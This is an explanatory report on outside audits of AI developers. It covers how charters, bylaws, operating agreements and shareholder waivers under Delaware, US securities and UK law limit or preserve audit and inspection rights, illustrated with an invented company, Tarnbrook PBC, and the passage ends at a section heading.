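# Outside Audit of AI Developers: What Their Governing Documents Can Waive and Who Can Hold Them to Account

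## What is an outside audit, and which documents govern an AI developer?

AI developers are the organisations that train AI models. Most are companies, and a nonprofit or a trust controls some of them. In an outside audit, an independent party tests a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long examined company accounts this way, but audits of how developers handle safety and security are much newer. Whether an auditor gets access depends on the law, on contracts and on the developer's governing documents, which are the documents that establish an organisation and bind its insiders.

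In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons for outside audits. A developer's own staff cannot foresee every risk of a new system, and the company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release also earns money by releasing it. They argue that publishing more documents would help only to a limited extent, because developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential and because interpreting the documents takes expertise. Several of them work for groups that test models, so they have some stake in whether outside audits are adopted.

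Tarnbrook PBC is an invented AI developer that trains a chatbot and sells access to it. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. The Tarnbrook Foundation, a nonprofit corporation in the US state of Delaware, holds 60% of its voting shares, and outside investors hold the rest. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pairs a nonprofit with a PBC in a broadly similar way. Tarnbrook PBC also owns Tarnbrook Compute LLC, a limited liability company that leases its data centres. Tarnbrook PBC's website has a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In it, the company promises to test every new model before release for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon.

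### The parties and elements of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for professional accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance work on anything except past financial accounts. It requires an engagement to have at least three parties. In an audit of Tarnbrook PBC, the company is responsible for what is examined, the auditor examines it, and the intended users are the people the auditor expects to rely on the report: investors, business customers, a regulator, and perhaps the public. The company may be one of the users, but not the only one.

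The users of an audit report need not be outsiders. The IAASB gives the example of a supervisory board that wants assurance about information from the executive board of the same organisation. Likewise, the Tarnbrook Foundation's directors could hire an auditor to examine Tarnbrook PBC, and they could keep the report private. That would still be an outside audit, because the auditor is independent.

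"The public" is an awkward user. A parent worried about a teenager's use of the chatbot and an official worried about pandemics want different things from a report on Tarnbrook. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, an auditor who cannot name the users should at least be able to identify a typical one, because otherwise the auditor may have no way to judge whether the criteria suit the users.

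An audit has four elements: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. If Tarnbrook PBC states that it kept its promise on biological testing for all the models it released last year, that statement is the claim. In what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, the auditor takes the measurement instead of checking the company's. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the claim. They can come from law, a contract or a technical standard, and the IAASB also accepts less formal ones, such as an internal code of conduct or the number of times a committee should meet in a year. It rules out vague expectations. For example, "we take safety seriously" is too vague to audit against, but an auditor could check whether "a team outside the product group runs these tests before every release".

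The auditor might gather evidence by collecting test logs and release dates, interviewing staff, and rerunning some of the tests. The IAASB generally considers evidence more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly rather than by asking questions, and when it comes from outside the company.

The auditor states the conclusion in a written report, and its wording depends on the level of assurance, meaning the degree of confidence that the audit gives the people who rely on it. After a "reasonable assurance" engagement, the auditor gives a positive opinion on the claim. After a "limited assurance" engagement, which involves less work, the auditor reports only whether anything came up to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale of assurance for AI developers. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period under examination,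 so Tarnbrook could pass an audit covering last year and skip its tests next month.

When a company's own policy serves as the criteria, a company like Tarnbrook could earn a clean report by promising very little. Auditors who follow the IAASB's rules have to ask whether the criteria are relevant, complete and neutral, which catches some of these cases. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors test practices against regulation and industry best practice, and choose their own measures where the company's preselected ones fall short.

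### How an audit differs from its neighbours

An evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities or behaviour. If a laboratory finds that Tarnbrook's chatbot answers 40 of 100 hard virology questions correctly, an auditor may use that score as evidence. The score does not show whether Tarnbrook ran its own tests on time, or whether a score of 40 should have stopped the release. Accountants make a similar distinction. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without a conclusion, and the IAASB does not count this as assurance. Much outside testing of AI models is probably closer to this than to an audit. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly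 influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board. The team may know the company far better than an outsider does, but the company pays its members, so outsiders have little reason to take their word on a contested point.

A government inspector, by contrast, works under powers that a legislature has granted. The inspector does not need the company's invitation, and a bad finding may lead to an order or a fine. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but their testing of models before release belongs with evaluation because they did it by agreement with the developers. They found safety problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues recount.

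The financial audit is the most familiar kind of audit, but a clean opinion on Tarnbrook's accounts would give no information about its chatbot. The accounts describe past transactions, and accounting standards specify in detail how to present them. Safety auditors, by contrast, work with standards that are still unsettled and examine a system that changes as developers adjust both the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

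### The documents that constitute a developer

Most of the law that matters for Tarnbrook's governing documents is in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter sets out the company's name, purpose and classes of stock, and a public benefit corporation (PBC) must also name its public benefit. Founders may add nearly any provision about how the company will run and the powers of its directors and stockholders, as long as it does not conflict with state law.

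Insiders can amend a charter, and the procedure depends on the kind of corporation. In a stock corporation such as Tarnbrook PBC, the Delaware Code generally requires the board to adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes separately. With 60% of the votes, the Tarnbrook Foundation can normally pass or block an amendment, but it cannot start one without the PBC's board. The Foundation's charter is easier to change because the Foundation is a nonstock corporation. A majority of its governing body can amend the charter unless the charter also requires a vote of members, though charity law may add limits.

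Founders can make a charter provision harder to remove. Delaware law lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, and that requirement can't be removed by a smaller vote. If Tarnbrook's founders had put an audit clause in the PBC's charter and required 80% of the votes to change it, the Foundation's 60% would not be enough.

Bylaws set a company's working rules for meetings, committees and officers, and the rights and powers of directors, stockholders and employees. The charter and the law override them in any conflict. Once a company has sold stock, its stockholders can amend the bylaws. The charter can give directors the same power, but stockholders keep theirs. So if directors with this power adopt a bylaw that requires a yearly safety audit, they can ordinarily repeal it at a later meeting, and the stockholders can vote it back in.

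An operating agreement governs an LLC much as a charter and bylaws govern a corporation. The Delaware Code defines it as any agreement of the owners, called members, about the company's affairs, whether written, oral or implied. It binds members and managers even if they don't sign it. Its wording largely determines who can amend it. Mondaq's *DiDonato v. Campus Eye Management, LLC* summarises a January 2024 case in which the agreement allowed the manager to amend it with the written consent of all members. The Delaware court held that no amendment could be made without the manager. The lawyers Smith and Miller warn against agreements that give one group of members broad power to rewrite them at the others' expense. Tarnbrook Compute LLC's only member is Tarnbrook PBC, so it has no minority owner to object to an amendment.

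A trust agreement is a document that transfers property to trustees and binds them to use it as instructed. Its terms and state trust law determine who may change it, and sometimes a court must approve the change. Trusts matter here because the property can be shares. If Tarnbrook's founders had placed a special class of stock with trustees, the agreement would govern how the trustees voted, while the PBC's charter would set the class's voting power. Judging how secure the arrangement was would require reading both documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a trust with a role in choosing its directors.

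All of these papers operate among insiders. The chatbot's users have signed none of them and have no vote on them.

### Default rules, mandatory rules and company policies

These documents can override some rules of company law but not others. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule applies whatever they agree. The Delaware Code's provision on how many directors must attend before a board can act contains both. The default is a majority, which the bylaws may lower unless the charter forbids it. Under the mandatory rule, the bylaws may never lower it below one third.

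The balance between the two differs a great deal by legal form. Molk (2021), in *How Do LLC Owners Contract Around Default Statutory Protections?*, points out that most protections for LLC owners are only defaults, which they can waive, whereas other business forms leave owners less room to do so. In the Delaware Code, the recurring phrase "unless otherwise provided in a limited liability company agreement" usually marks a default. The state's declared policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", in the 2026 wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement*.

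Fiduciary duty, the duty of directors or managers to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its owners, shows how far that freedom reaches. According to the law firm Akin Gump, it applies by default in a Delaware LLC. The LLC's agreement may "expand, restrict, or eliminate" it, according to the statute quoted in Nossaman's *Lessons in LLC Governance*. The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one party from using gaps in the contract to defeat the bargain. Corporations have firmer limits. For instance, no charter or bylaw may bar stockholders from bringing claims in Delaware's courts about a breach of directors' duties. The same clause could therefore be valid for Tarnbrook's LLC but invalid for its PBC.

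In a waiver, a person gives up a right they hold. Tarnbrook's stockholders can waive protections that belong to stockholders, but not a customer's rights.

Tarnbrook's safety framework is a company policy, separate from the statute and the governing documents. Managers wrote it, and they or the board can rewrite it by an ordinary decision, with no stockholder vote and no filing with the state. Employees follow it because their employer tells them to. An auditor can use it as criteria, but the company can depart from it without breaching its charter or bylaws, even though the board may have approved it and executives may cite it in public. If stockholders adopted the testing promise as a bylaw, the promise would become part of a governing document. A legislature or a customer could also attach consequences to breaking the policy, and the duty would then come from the statute or the contract.

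### Accountability

An audit produces information that somebody has to be able to use. Under the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a person or organisation (the "actor") is accountable to a "forum" if the actor must explain and defend its conduct there, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition fits a company well enough.

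Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that sanctions at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He counts informal sanctions such as ruinous publicity, and he does not require the forum to impose them itself. Many public audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they depend on a parliament to apply pressure. Auditors of AI developers are usually in a similar position.

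On this definition, transparency is only a precondition for accountability. If Tarnbrook PBC publishes a long safety report but nobody in particular can question the company about it, the company is transparent but not accountable. Suppose instead that an auditor sends findings to the Foundation's board, which summons the PBC's chief executive to explain them and can use its 60% of the votes to replace the PBC's directors. The PBC is then accountable to the Foundation, even if the findings never reach the public. Whether users should trust the Foundation as a forum is a separate question, particularly if the same people sit on both boards.

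### Four sources of a right to audit

A statute could give an outsider the right to examine Tarnbrook. For example, a legislature might require developers above a certain size to hire an independent auditor each year. Tarnbrook's directors and stockholders could not waive that requirement, and a public authority would normally enforce it.

An audit requirement could come from a contract with an outsider. A hospital group that buys access to Tarnbrook's chatbot might insist on sending in its own auditor, and lenders sometimes make similar demands. Tarnbrook cannot change such a term alone, and the hospital group can sue if the company refuses to let the auditor in. The hospital group can also give up this right, perhaps for a lower price, and its patients would have no say in that decision.

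A company's governing documents can also require an audit. The Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it does not require anyone independent to check the report. The charter or bylaws may add a periodic third-party certification and may also require the company to make the report public. Delaware also allows a charter provision to depend on outside events, including a decision by another person or body, so a charter could in principle tie a board's powers to an auditor's finding. Insiders with enough votes can later remove any of these provisions.

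Finally, a company can promise to be audited. Tarnbrook PBC, for example, might announce that it will let outside experts review every major model. Bovens recognises self-imposed obligations and gives voluntary audits as his example, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the idea, includes moral and practical obligations alongside formal ones. But Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and a promise that the company can withdraw at any time only weakly meets that condition. Unless a law on misleading statements applies, the main consequence of breaking the promise is damage to the company's reputation.

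The same audit can rest on more than one of these. If Tarnbrook copies its public promise into the hospital group's contract, the hospital group gains a right it can enforce in court, and it keeps that right even if Tarnbrook later deletes the promise from its website.

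## Can a company's charter, bylaws or operating agreement waive outside audit?

Delaware law does not require a private corporation, meaning one whose shares do not trade on a public market, to have any outside audit, so its charter usually has nothing to waive. The closest provision in the Delaware Code lets stockholders inspect a corporation's annual financial statements, but it does not require those statements to be audited. If the corporation has none, a court may order it to produce whatever serves the same function. Tarnbrook PBC could go for years without an independent accountant seeing its books, unless its investors or lenders bargained for an audit, as they often do.

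The rights that companies ask owners to waive are rights to information, which are weaker than a right to audit. A stockholder who exercises them can read existing documents but cannot rerun a test or question the staff. Still, the stockholder may learn enough from the documents to sue the directors or vote against them.

### What stockholders and directors may inspect

Section 220 of the General Corporation Law lets any stockholder inspect a corporation's books and records for a proper purpose, however few shares they hold. The stockholder may also send an attorney or another agent, so an investor with one share in Tarnbrook PBC could send an expert in AI testing. The stockholder must make a demand in writing and under oath, and describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can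 ask the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most corporate disputes, to order the inspection.

Before 2025 the statute did not define "books and records", and judges sometimes ordered companies to produce emails. The legislature narrowed the right in March 2025 out of concern that inspections had become too burdensome for corporations, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). The section now contains a closed list of nine kinds of document. The most useful for safety are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with board or committee actions. The list also includes the charter, the bylaws, recent communications to stockholders and three years of annual financial statements.

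The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions. If a company lacks certain listed records, such as minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent. The court may also order other specific records, but only if the stockholder shows a compelling need. The statute requires clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard in a civil case, that they are necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose.

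Suppose Tarnbrook PBC released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the safety team sent the directors a memo before the board voted on the release, a stockholder could ask for it. If the team only posted its concerns in an internal chat channel and the board never discussed the release, those messages would not be on the list.

Directors who never ask for safety reports therefore leave little for stockholders to inspect, but they take a legal risk. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no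 system for monitoring food safety. A stockholder of an AI developer could make a similar argument about model safety, though the company's lawyers would answer that a board must monitor risks but need not hire an outside auditor to do so.

In *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, Mitchell (2026), a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, applied the new list to a dispute between a healthcare company and a former consultant who owned some of its shares. Mitchell ordered the company to produce minutes, financial statements and any investor presentations that its sole director had considered, but not emails, text messages or presentations that never reached the director.

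Only the last of Keesling's four demands counted. He sent two before he owned any shares, and he did not make the third under oath. He had asked to exercise stock options in April 2025 but became a stockholder only when the board issued the shares in September. This matters for AI developers because much of their staff's stake in the company may be in options, and an employee who holds only options cannot use section 220.

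The purpose of an inspection must relate to the person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing one's shares qualifies, as does investigating mismanagement if the stockholder has some evidence from which a court could infer wrongdoing. Mitchell describes this evidence standard as the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law, and *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) finds that stating a proper purpose is still a low bar after the amendments. In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of an inspection claim. Someone who bought a share of Tarnbrook out of fear of a pandemic would still do better to ask about the directors' conduct than about public health. Because Tarnbrook is a PBC, the stockholder could also argue that a stockholder's interest includes the company's public benefit.

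What the stockholder learns may stay private, because the company may impose reasonable limits on how the stockholder uses or distributes the records. The company may also redact passages that do not specifically relate to the stated purpose, and it can require the stockholder to agree that any later complaint will incorporate all the information in the records. A judge can then read a quoted sentence in context, which may help companies defeat *Caremark* claims, according to the Harvard Law School Forum.

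A stockholder can sometimes inspect a subsidiary's records too, such as those of Tarnbrook Compute LLC, which leases the data centres. When Tarnbrook PBC does not already have the records but could obtain them through its control of the LLC, the stockholder has no right to inspect them if doing so would breach an existing agreement with an unaffiliated company. A confidentiality clause in a data centre lease could therefore block the inspection.

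Directors have a broader right to inspect records than stockholders do. A director may examine the listed records and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. A Tarnbrook director could therefore ask for raw test logs that no stockholder would ordinarily see. But the right ends when the director leaves office. Chancery Pulse's *This Period at a Glance* (2026) summarises *Dinsmore v. Tribal Ready, PBC*, in which stockholders removed a director by written consent before he sued for access. The court dismissed his claim because he was no longer a director. The Tarnbrook Foundation, with 60% of the votes, could probably remove a director who asked awkward questions, as long as the charter gave it that power.

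### Whether stockholders can sign the right away

A charter cannot remove stockholders' right to inspect company records. In *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?*, the Delaware judge Travis Laster quotes a 1926 decision about Penn-Beaver Oil, whose charter let the directors refuse any stockholder's request to examine its records. The court held the provision "unauthorized and ineffective". The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the same rule for bylaws, but reports that companies increasingly have stockholders waive the right in separate agreements. The model investors' agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body for investors in young companies, includes a waiver.

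In *Stealth Governance* (2022), the law professor Jill Fisch argues that companies seem to use shareholder agreements partly to avoid mandatory rules that would limit the same terms in a charter or bylaw. She is particularly worried about minority shareholders in private companies.

Those who favour enforcing the agreements argue that a stockholder who signs one has actually consented to it, whereas a stockholder accepts a charter merely by owning shares and may never have read it. Laster relied on this distinction in *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (2023), a leading Delaware opinion on the subject. He wrote that stockholders can accept tighter limits on their rights through a private agreement than a charter or bylaws could impose. The agreement in that case was a promise not to sue over a sale of the company, and he would not let it protect intentional wrongdoing.

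In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced stockholders' waiver of their appraisal right, which is the right to have a court set a fair value for their shares after a merger. It did so because the stockholders were sophisticated and informed, had lawyers and bargaining power, and received something valuable in exchange. The court also accepted that some features are so essential to a corporation that nobody can waive them, but it did not count appraisal among them.

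Inspection rights may be different, since a stockholder who cannot see the records may never find out that there is anything to sue about. In 2020, the Delaware Court of Chancery heard a dispute between the e-cigarette company Juul and Daniel Grove, a stockholder who had signed several waivers of his rights under section 220 but made his demand under a California statute instead. According to the court, that statute covers any corporation with its main executive office in California, wherever it is incorporated. *Juul Labs, Inc. v. Grove*, a case summary from Midpage, explains that the waivers did not cover the California right but that Delaware law governed inspection anyway. The court did not decide whether the waivers were valid in Delaware. Many AI developers also have a California office and a Delaware charter.

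In Keesling's case, in August 2026, Mitchell read the earlier cases as allowing a stockholder to waive section 220 rights in a private agreement if the waiver is clear, knowing and voluntary. Keesling's waiver was clear because it was a separate, accurately titled section of his option agreement. But Mitchell refused to enforce it because Keesling had no lawyer, did not negotiate the section, and was unsure what he owned. The parties could still challenge Mitchell's report before a judge.

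A stockholder can also lose the right through a general release of claims. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corp* (2026), Bernstein had signed a redemption agreement containing such a release. Mitchell recounts that the court enforced the release against his demand for records under ordinary rules of contract interpretation, without testing whether he had waived the right knowingly and voluntarily. Mitchell still contrasted the case with Keesling, because Bernstein had negotiated his agreement through counsel.

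Laster has raised an objection that Mitchell did not address. In 2024 the legislature added section 122(18), which lets a corporation agree with its stockholders to restrict what it may do. Laster points out that these agreements generally cannot include a term that the charter could not. Since a charter cannot remove inspection rights, he asks whether the new section also invalidates waivers of those rights. One possible answer is that the section limits only what stockholders can enforce against the company, whereas the company enforces a waiver against a stockholder.

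If Mitchell's approach holds, an AI developer would find it hardest to enforce waivers against its own staff, who tend to receive standard option agreements and seldom have a lawyer review them. The large investors who could give a binding waiver are also best able to negotiate access to the same information in return.

### How far an LLC agreement can go

Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC member can obtain "true and full information" about the company's business and financial condition, its tax returns, and other information that is just and reasonable. But the manager may withhold trade secrets and anything else the manager believes in good faith is not in the company's best interest to disclose. A manager could easily withhold model weights and security tests on these grounds.

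The LLC agreement or a later amendment may also restrict the right itself. The amendment needs the approval of all members unless the agreement sets a different procedure. If the agreement lets a majority amend it, the majority can reduce the minority's access after the minority has invested.

The question in *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC* (Gibbs, 2026) was whether an operating agreement could waive all of a member's inspection rights. Dena and Rick Bengson had sold their business to a company owned by Elevate for cash and a share in Elevate. They signed papers binding them to Elevate's operating agreement, in which members waived inspection rights "to the fullest extent permitted by applicable law". When Elevate sold the business in July 2025, the Bengsons wanted records to check their payout. Elevate sent a summary and later offered to let an independent accounting firm spend one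 day examining records that Elevate selected. The Bengsons refused and sued.

Their lawyers argued that the LLC Act allows an agreement to "eliminate" fiduciary duties but only to "restrict" information rights, and that a manager could swindle members with impunity if they had no access to information. Gibbs, also a magistrate, replied that the Bengsons had waived the right, rather than Elevate eliminating it, and that nothing in the Act forbids a waiver. The Bengsons were sophisticated, had received cash and units in the deal, and did not claim to have been unaware of the clause. Gibbs acknowledged legal and academic support for treating section 220 as mandatory in corporations, but held that the LLC Act's policy in favour of freedom of contract called for a different result.

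The distinction between eliminating a right and waiving it seems slight when the waiver is in an operating agreement that every member must join. A more persuasive reason is that the legislature chose to leave LLC investors mostly to their contracts, and investors know this when they buy in. The parties had agreed to treat the decision as final, so the next step would be an ordinary appeal.

An LLC agreement can also remove the duties that might otherwise push a manager towards an audit. If the agreement eliminates fiduciary duties, a manager who refuses a safety audit for selfish reasons does not breach any duty of loyalty to the members. The Delaware Code gives a corporation's charter less freedom, however. The charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. Stockholders can therefore still seek damages under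 *Caremark*, whatever the charter says about liability.

An LLC agreement cannot waive the implied covenant of good faith, but the covenant protects only the bargain that the members made. If a hypothetical Tarnbrook Compute LLC promised an outside investor a yearly security audit "on a date chosen by the manager" and the manager never chose a date, the investor could argue that the manager was using a gap in the wording to defeat the promise. If the agreement expressly ruled out security audits, the covenant would not require one. Before its reorganisation in 2025, OpenAI ran its commercial business through an LLC, so these rules governed its relationship with its investors.

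### What a public benefit corporation owes its stockholders

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The Delaware Code requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so Tarnbrook's directors could set an objective of "expanding access to helpful AI", measure it by the number of users, and comply without mentioning biological testing. Stockholders could still ask for the statement under section 220, since it is a communication to stockholders generally.

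Outside certification is optional for a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its charter or bylaws may require it, or require the company to use a third-party standard. In an ordinary corporation, directors may object that a stockholder bylaw ordering them to hire a safety auditor interferes with their power to manage the company. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw would be invalid if it forced directors to spend money even when their fiduciary duties required them not to. Stockholders of a PBC have a better answer to this objection, because the statute expressly allows their bylaws to require certification.

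A stockholder who thinks a PBC's directors failed to balance these interests against profit faces several obstacles. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the director has no conflict of interest, so the charter can excuse such a director from damages for it. Directors also owe no duty under these provisions to the people who are supposed to benefit.

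To sue over the balancing duty, plaintiffs must also together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If Tarnbrook PBC were worth $50 billion, that would be $1 billion of stock. If the company listed its shares on a national exchange, plaintiffs would need the lesser of 2% or $2 million of stock. The Foundation easily meets either threshold, so it could sue over a decision to skip safety tests. A worried employee almost certainly could not while the company is private. The threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so the same employee could still make a section 220 demand if they owned a share.

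### When a company lists its shares or is a charity

Once a company lists its shares in the United States, its stockholders can no longer waive an outside audit. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the rules under it require an annual report with accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed the exchanges to require an audit committee of independent directors that appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. The exchanges excuse companies with a majority owner from some of their rules on board independence, but not from the audit committee requirement. If Tarnbrook PBC listed, it would therefore need an audit committee despite the Foundation's 60% stake.

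The 1934 Act also voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with it, so an investor's agreement to give up the right to audited accounts under the Act would be unenforceable. Delaware courts ask whether a waiver of inspection rights was clear and informed, but a waiver of federal securities law is void however sophisticated the investor was.

The compulsory audit covers financial reporting. The auditor reads the rest of the annual report for conflicts with the accounts, but does not test statements that the company's models are safe. A false safety statement could mislead investors and expose the company to a fraud claim, whether or not an auditor checked it.

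Some private companies also have to file audited accounts, because the 1934 Act generally applies to a company with more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 stockholders of record. That count leaves out many employees who received their shares as pay. The audit committee rule, however, applies only to listed companies.

State law may require a charity to have an audit. California requires charities with gross revenue of $2 million or more, not counting certain government grants, to have an independent accountant audit their annual financial statements and to make the statements public. An incorporated charity's board must also appoint an audit committee that excludes the charity's staff. The rule exempts hospitals, schools and religious bodies, but it can apply to charities from other states that operate or hold charitable assets in California. If the Tarnbrook Foundation had its offices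 in San Francisco, its Delaware charter could not excuse it from the rule, which the attorney general enforces for the public.

This audit is also financial, and it gives nobody outside the Foundation a right to question its safety decisions. Delaware's inspection rules apply to nonstock corporations, with members in place of stockholders. But if the charter and bylaws do not define the members, the Delaware Code treats the people who elect the governing body as the members. If the Foundation's directors elect their own successors, only the directors have inspection rights.

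### A minority's right to an audit in the UK

UK law lets minority shareholders require an audit, a power Delaware law does not give them. The Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have its annual accounts audited unless it qualifies for an exemption, and the main exemption is for small companies. Even if a company is exempt, members who hold at least 10% of the issued share capital, or 10% of any class of shares, can require an audit for a particular year. They must give notice after that year begins and at least a month before it ends. They do not need to suspect wrongdoing or give a reason. Nothing in the Act lets the company's articles, its equivalent of a charter and bylaws, take this power away.

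If Tarnbrook were a small UK company, an investor with 10% could require an independent audit of its accounts even if the board and the majority owner objected. A Delaware investor with 10% can only ask to read the accounts, which will be unaudited if the company has never hired an auditor. Neither investor can demand an audit of the company's safety testing. The power to require an audit would matter mainly at start-ups, because most AI developers of any size are too large for the UK exemption. Still, it shows that a legislature can give minority investors a right to call in an outside auditor without requiring every company to be audited.

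### One clause and four tests

Suppose Tarnbrook PBC's charter includes the clause "no outside safety audit without board consent." Whether the clause stops a particular audit depends on who holds the right to that audit, where the right comes from, whether the holder agreed to the clause, and whether a statute forbids the waiver.

| Who wants the audit | Where the right comes from | Did they agree to the clause? | Does a statute forbid the waiver? | Result |
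|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who wants to invite an evaluator | Tarnbrook's public promise | Yes, as an employee under company rules | No | The board can refuse |
| An investor with 3% of the shares | Section 220, for inspection only | Only by owning shares | Yes, for inspection | The investor can read board papers but cannot send in testers |
| The Tarnbrook Foundation | Its votes, and section 220 | By owning shares | Yes, for inspection | The board can refuse, but the Foundation can replace the directors |
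| A hospital group that buys access to the chatbot | Its own contract | No | No statute needed | Tarnbrook must admit the auditor or breach the contract |
| A regulator | A statute that requires an audit | No | Yes, since a charter cannot override the law | The clause has no effect |

For the people in the first three rows, the clause changes little, because Delaware law never gave them a right to a safety audit. The clause mainly stops managers from inviting an auditor without asking the directors. It also blocks the Foundation from using its votes to adopt a bylaw that requires an audit, because a charter overrides a bylaw. The Foundation would first have to elect directors who would consent to an audit or propose removing the clause. If the clause were in the bylaws instead, the Foundation could repeal it on its own.

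The 3% investor's position changes if the investor also signs a waiver of section 220 rights. A pension fund with experienced lawyers would probably lose access to the board papers under the reasoning in *Manti* and *Keesling*. An engineer who got the same form with a stock grant might keep access. If Tarnbrook Compute LLC had outside members, its operating agreement could remove their access more securely than the PBC's charter could, as the Bengsons found.

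If a Tarnbrook executive signed the hospital group's contract without asking the board, in breach of the clause, the hospital group could probably still enforce its audit right. A business can usually rely on an executive's apparent authority to sign ordinary contracts unless it knows that the authority is limited. Tarnbrook could discipline the executive, but it would have to let the auditor in or pay damages. A careful hospital group would ask for the board's written consent before signing.

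The clause does not bind the chatbot's users, who never agreed to the charter. Any claim they have against Tarnbrook comes from other law, such as consumer protection or negligence, and the directors cannot defeat it by refusing an audit.

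## Which duties to users and the public survive such a waiver, and who can enforce them?

Tarnbrook's charter cannot reduce what the company owes the chatbot's users, who never agreed to it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Boilermakers Local 154 Retirement Fund v. Chevron Corporation* (2013) is a leading opinion on whom such documents bind. The boards of the oil company Chevron and the logistics company FedEx had each adopted, without a stockholder vote, a bylaw that sent lawsuits about the company's internal affairs to Delaware courts. Several stockholders, including two pension funds, argued that directors could not impose such a term alone. The court upheld both bylaws. The companies' charters gave directors the power to adopt bylaws, so anyone who bought shares had accepted in advance any valid bylaws the directors later wrote.

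That reasoning does not extend to customers, who buy no shares. The court also stressed that the two bylaws governed only suits "brought by stockholders as stockholders". If the chatbot harmed a Tarnbrook investor's son, a bylaw could decide where the investor sues the directors for poor oversight, but not where the family sues the company over the injury.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020) somewhat expanded what charters can regulate. The charters of Blue Apron, Roku and Stitch Fix required stockholders to bring claims under the Securities Act of 1933 in federal court. That Act lets investors sue over false statements in the documents a company files when it offers shares to the public. The Court of Chancery had struck the provisions down because the claims came from federal law, not Delaware corporate law. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that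 preparing those documents is part of managing a company and dealing with its stockholders, so a charter may regulate where such "intra-corporate" litigation takes place.

A charter may regulate "the management of the business", but the law firm Morris James reads *Salzberg* as saying that it cannot regulate "external affairs", such as a personal injury on the company's premises or a claim under a commercial contract. On that reading, a charter could not cover the handling of customers' complaints by treating it as part of managing the business. In 2025 the legislature set a similar limit. A charter or bylaw may now choose the court for business-related claims outside Delaware's corporate law, but only for stockholders suing as stockholders, and at least one Delaware court with jurisdiction must stay open to them.

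Governing documents still affect outsiders indirectly, because they determine which entity holds the money. If Tarnbrook PBC runs the chatbot, an injured user would sue the PBC. The user could not ordinarily collect from the Tarnbrook Foundation merely because it holds 60% of the votes, since stockholders are not liable for a corporation's debts. The user would have to show that the Foundation itself did something wrong, or persuade a court to ignore the separation between the two, which courts seldom do. A charter clause that excuses directors from damages does not protect them from a user's suit, because it covers only claims by the company and its stockholders. But the company can often agree to pay a director's legal costs, so a director who loses such a suit may bear little of the loss.

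### Misleading claims

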